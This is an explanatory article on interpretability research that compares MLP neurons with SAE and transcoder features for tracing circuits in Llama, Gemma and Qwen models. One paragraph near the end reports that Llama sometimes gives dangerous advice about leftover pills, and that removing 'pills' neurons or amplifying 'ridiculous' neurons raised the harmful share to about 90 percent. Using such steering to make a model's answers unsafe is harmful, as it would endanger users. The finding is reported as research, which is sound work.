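Here a is the unit's activation on the sentence, a′ is its activation on the partner sentence, and m is the difference between the two verb logits. If a neuron's activation is 3 on a sentence with a plural subject and 1 on its singular partner, and the gradient is 0.4, its score is 0.8. For a sentence without a partner, a′ is zero and the score is ordinary gradient times activation.

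RelP holds the model's nonlinear steps fixed when it computes the gradient, as researchers do for attribution graphs. These steps include the attention patterns and the factors by which the model rescales the residual stream.

The MLPs need one more rule. In Llama, a neuron's activation is a product,

a = s · g · u,

where g and u are two weighted sums of the MLP's input and s depends on g. RelP treats s as a constant, but the product of g and u remains. Suppose that s is 0.88, g is 2 and u is 3, so that a is 5.28. Gradient times activation credits g with 5.28 and u with 5.28, twice the total. This is the same double counting as with xy, the small function that needs both neurons. RelP halves the gradient wherever two such quantities multiply each other, so g and u get 2.64 each. Without this rule, credit would double every time a path went through an MLP.

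With these changes, the scores add up from layer to layer. About 200 neurons chosen by these scores were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons.

### What the unit and the method each contributed

The main result reflects two changes made together, replacing MLP outputs with neurons and integrated gradients with RelP. Arora and colleagues also report the intermediate combinations, so readers can separate the effects of the two changes.

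| Unit | Integrated gradients | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs | Circuits about 100 times larger than with neurons | More faithful than with integrated gradients |
| MLP neurons | Circuits somewhat larger than with SAE features | Nearly perfect with about 200 neurons |
| SAE features of MLP outputs | Circuits somewhat smaller than with neurons | Slight improvement |

Most of the reduction in circuit size comes from the choice of unit, and the rest comes from the choice of method. Neurons match SAE features only when traced with RelP. Another method may give a different result, and would probably select a different set of neurons. In Li and Subramani's comparison of RelP with a form of integrated gradients, the two methods' neuron circuits had an average overlap of only 0.16, even less than their circuits of heads and blocks.

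The neurons' advantage over MLP outputs also appeared in two Gemma 2 models, where wider SAEs did not produce noticeably smaller circuits. But this task is easy to explain with a small circuit. The sentences follow fixed templates, so setting a neuron to its average preserves whatever all the sentences have in common. The 200 neurons therefore explain why the model predicted "are" rather than "is", but not why it predicted a verb. The attention heads were not among the candidate units and kept working normally.

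The connections are much less compact. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the circuit needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness of more than 80 percent, which is too many for a person to read.

The comparison also used SAEs, not transcoders, so it did not directly test the units in Anthropic's graphs. To test those units, the team used one of Anthropic's own examples.

### From Dallas to Austin

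Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They used RelP to trace back from the five highest logits and kept the neurons responsible for at least 0.5 percent of the total. After they removed 12 neurons that appear in every circuit, 257 remained. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, which match those in Anthropic's graph.

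| Group | Neurons | What some of them respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | The word "capital"; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | The word "state"; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | Phrases about capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un", in one case |

The researchers tested each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that matched the group's name. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model named another state's capital. Steering the "state" group did not change the top answer, perhaps because other neurons carry the same information or because the group matters little for this question.

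One neuron in the "say a capital" group had a consistent effect across all 50 questions. Rescaling it by factors between 0 and 2 switched the top answer from the capital to the state for most of them. A single neuron can therefore have a large and understandable effect on an answer.

This is good evidence that the two-step reasoning is visible in neurons, without a transcoder, but weaker evidence that neurons make a readable explanation. The team left out 234 of the 257 neurons and chose the rest partly because their descriptions made sense. The names also depend on the question. A neuron for words ending in "un" belongs under "say Austin" only because the other neurons suggest that meaning. Like other steering tests, these do not measure how much each group contributed at its normal strength.

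### Transcoder features that copy neurons

If neurons and transcoder features give such similar graphs, the two kinds of unit may overlap. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for *neuron features*, which are transcoder features that read from and write to nearly the same directions as a single neuron.

A neuron in these models does not obviously read a single direction, because its activation is a product of two weighted sums, g and u. When the activation is large, however, s is close to 1 and the activation is roughly g · u. Its gradient with respect to the MLP's input is then

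u · w_gate + g · w_up,

where w_gate and w_up are the weights that produce g and u. If g and u are about equal in size, this points along w_up + w_gate when u is positive and along w_up − w_gate when u is negative. Each neuron therefore counts as two units, one for positive and one for negative activations. The split also removes some apparent confusion. One neuron in the grammar task responded to the English "it" when positive and to various Russian and Ukrainian nouns and pronouns when negative.

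The study covered 13 public transcoders. The table shows some of them, measured about two thirds of the way through the model. A feature counts as a neuron feature here if its read and write directions each have a cosine similarity above 0.6 with those of the same neuron.

| Model | Share of the transcoder's features | Share of feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |
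| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4.5% | 47.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32,000 features) | 39.4% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (cross-layer) | 13.0% | 38.0% |

Neuron features are a minority of each list, but on average they are active more than ten times as often as the others. They therefore make up over half of the activity at this depth in most of the transcoders. They are much rarer in early layers. In attribution graphs, they account for at least 40 percent of the nodes in the last third of the layers for all but one transcoder, which falls just below that. Much of the later part of a typical transcoder graph therefore consists of features that are effectively neurons.

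Neuron features also account for most of the transcoders' faithfulness, as measured by gradients. Shabalin and Piotrowski computed the gradient of every MLP output with respect to every MLP input, and compared these gradients with the transcoder's. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, their cosine similarity was about 0.3. It was equally high with the neuron features alone, but only about 0.05 with all the other features together. The neurons themselves did at least as well as the transcoder when limited to the same number of active units.

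Gradients describe only tiny changes, but in one case the researchers also tested the effect of removing the features. An earlier study had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. Ablating the transcoder features that copy those neurons lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3 to 30.6 percent.

Retraining gave less consistent results. The researchers trained pairs of transcoders from different random starting weights and counted the features that appeared in both. With a TopK design and 65,000 features, about 13,000 recurred, of which 9,600 were neuron features. This suggests that the features a transcoder reliably learns are mostly copies of neurons. But with JumpReLU, a design in which each feature has its own activation threshold, about 67,000 out of 262,000 features recurred and only 13,000 features matched neurons. At least 54,000 stable features therefore did not match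 any single neuron. The paper does not explain them, but they are a good reason not to dismiss the features that don't match neurons as noise.

### What transcoders add

Transcoders reproduce an MLP's output more accurately than its most active neurons do. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only those neurons in Gemma 3 4B, the error was larger than the variance of the output itself, so predicting the average every time would have been more accurate. But after they trained a linear correction for the dropped neurons' output, the model's next-word probabilities stayed closer to the original than with transcoders, even though the MLP output was still less accurate. So some of what transcoders reproduce has little effect on what the model predicts. The correction had to be trained, however, which weakens the argument that neurons can be used without any training.

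In attribution graphs with 10 to 100 active units per token, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders accounted for more of the model's computation than neurons did, but the TopK transcoders did not.

Transcoders have their clearest advantage over neurons with rare, specific things. The researchers took 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", and searched for the one unit that best distinguished each pair from its separate words. They checked whether the text that most strongly activated this unit contained the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6 percent of the transcoder features and none of the neurons. In Qwen 3 4B, the figures were 21.7 and 0.6 percent. An ordinary TopK transcoder reached only 2.6 percent, so the result depends heavily on how the transcoder is trained.

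The neurons do contain information about word pairs such as "social security", since a classifier given eight neurons recognised them almost perfectly. But no single neuron is devoted to "social security", so a neuron-based explanation would have to list several neurons that each respond to other things as well. On 113 broader tasks, such as recognising sentiment or programming languages, the best single neuron did at least as well on average as the best transcoder feature.

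Transcoder features also keep their meaning better at weaker activations. In one test, a language model was given ten excerpts that activate one unit and ten that activate another, and had to identify which unit a new excerpt activated. Scores for neurons and transcoder features were about equal when the excerpts came only from the strongest activations, but fell noticeably further for neurons when the excerpts came from the whole range. This fits the pattern in the toy models of superposition.

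When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three neurons in layer 22, each of which also responds to unrelated things. Transcoder features at that point combine two to four neurons, and some of these combinations respond only to red. A single "red" feature in the graph is much easier to understand than three ambiguous neurons. However, this example comes from one prompt, and the researchers are unsure how far the model itself represents such features.

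Learned features do not seem to make circuits much more consistent across examples of a task, though. In Li and Subramani's trial, circuits of SAE features varied nearly as much as circuits of neurons.

### Sorting a circuit's neurons into groups

A list of 257 neurons needs grouping before anyone can read it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automate this step by comparing what neurons do in the circuit. Each neuron gets two profiles for every question. One records how much each word of the question contributed to the neuron's activation, and the other how much the neuron contributed to each possible answer. If A and C are the cosine similarities of two neurons' input and output profiles, with negative values set to zero, the neurons' overall similarity is

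2 · A · C / (A + C).

With A = 0.9 and C = 0.6, this is 0.72. If both neurons respond to "Dallas" but one raises the logit for "Austin" and the other lowers it, C is zero and so is the overall similarity. The formula therefore separates neurons with opposite effects, which would otherwise cancel out. ADAG averages these similarities over many questions and divides the neurons into as many clusters as the researcher chooses.

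Language models then write descriptions of each cluster, and another model tries to predict the cluster's profiles from the description alone. On the hand-made groups for the Dallas question, descriptions of the inputs by a human expert and a language model led to almost equally accurate predictions, with average correlations of 0.78 and 0.77 respectively. For the effects on the output, the language model's descriptions did better, with 0.81 against 0.65. The language model had some advantage in this comparison, because the researchers kept the best of its 20 attempts at each description.

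The team divided the neurons for all 50 questions about capitals into 64 clusters. For the question about Dallas, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 percent. Removing a cluster labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, with 93.4 percent. Removing "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7 percent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 percent. But only three of the 25 clusters with reported results for this question brought "Austin" below 90 percent when removed. Many of the others, with labels such as "Iowa Cedar Rapids", had almost no effect. A graph of all these clusters would make the decision look far more complicated than it was.

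The clusters can also help explain mistakes. On a question whose answer was "Atlanta", the model ranked "Georgia" above "Atlanta", by about 63 to 34 percent. Removing the cluster "state name bias" put "Atlanta" ahead, by 44 to 34 percent.

Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt that sometimes leads Llama to give dangerous advice about leftover pills. Without any changes to the model, 28 percent of the answers were harmful. Removing 13 neurons that respond to the word "pills" raised this to 88 percent, so these neurons had been making the answers safer, although removing them also made more of the answers incoherent. Doubling the activations of 23 neurons that respond to "ridiculous", the user's word for earlier advice, raised the harmful share from 28 to 90 percent, and removing them lowered it to 12 percent. These groups connect particular words in the prompt to the model's answer, a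 connection that would be hard to see in a list of individual neurons.

Patel and colleagues use a simpler method. A language model describes each unit from the texts that activate it most, then sorts the descriptions into groups called supernodes. In Gemma 2 2B, with transcoder features as units, the method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions about capitals. When the researchers ran it on neurons for the same questions, it assigned only 21.6 percent of the neurons to groups, compared with 60.2 percent of the transcoder features. For one question about Vermont, it found a group for the state among the transcoder features but not among the neurons.

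This supports the view that transcoder features are easier to name, though the percentages exaggerate the difference. The graphs contained about 148 neurons but only 45 transcoder features on average, and the lowest-ranked neurons may have mattered less. The method actually grouped more neurons than features per question, 32 compared with 27. Sorting by description also suits units with one clear theme, while ADAG can group neurons that share little except their role in the answer.

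An accurate description of a unit can still leave out its role in the computation. When Patel and colleagues applied their method to about 200 addition problems, the groups of transcoder features did well on automatic tests of coherence. Yet only 12 of the 1,885 group names described a step in the arithmetic, and most referred only to digits or symbols. Arora and colleagues had found such steps among Llama's neurons by starting from the sums instead of the descriptions. They labelled 10,000 additions by the last digit of the answer and looked for neurons whose attribution scores separated one digit from the rest. For each of the ten digits, they found at least one neuron that did so with at least 90 percent reliability in comparisons of random pairs of sums.
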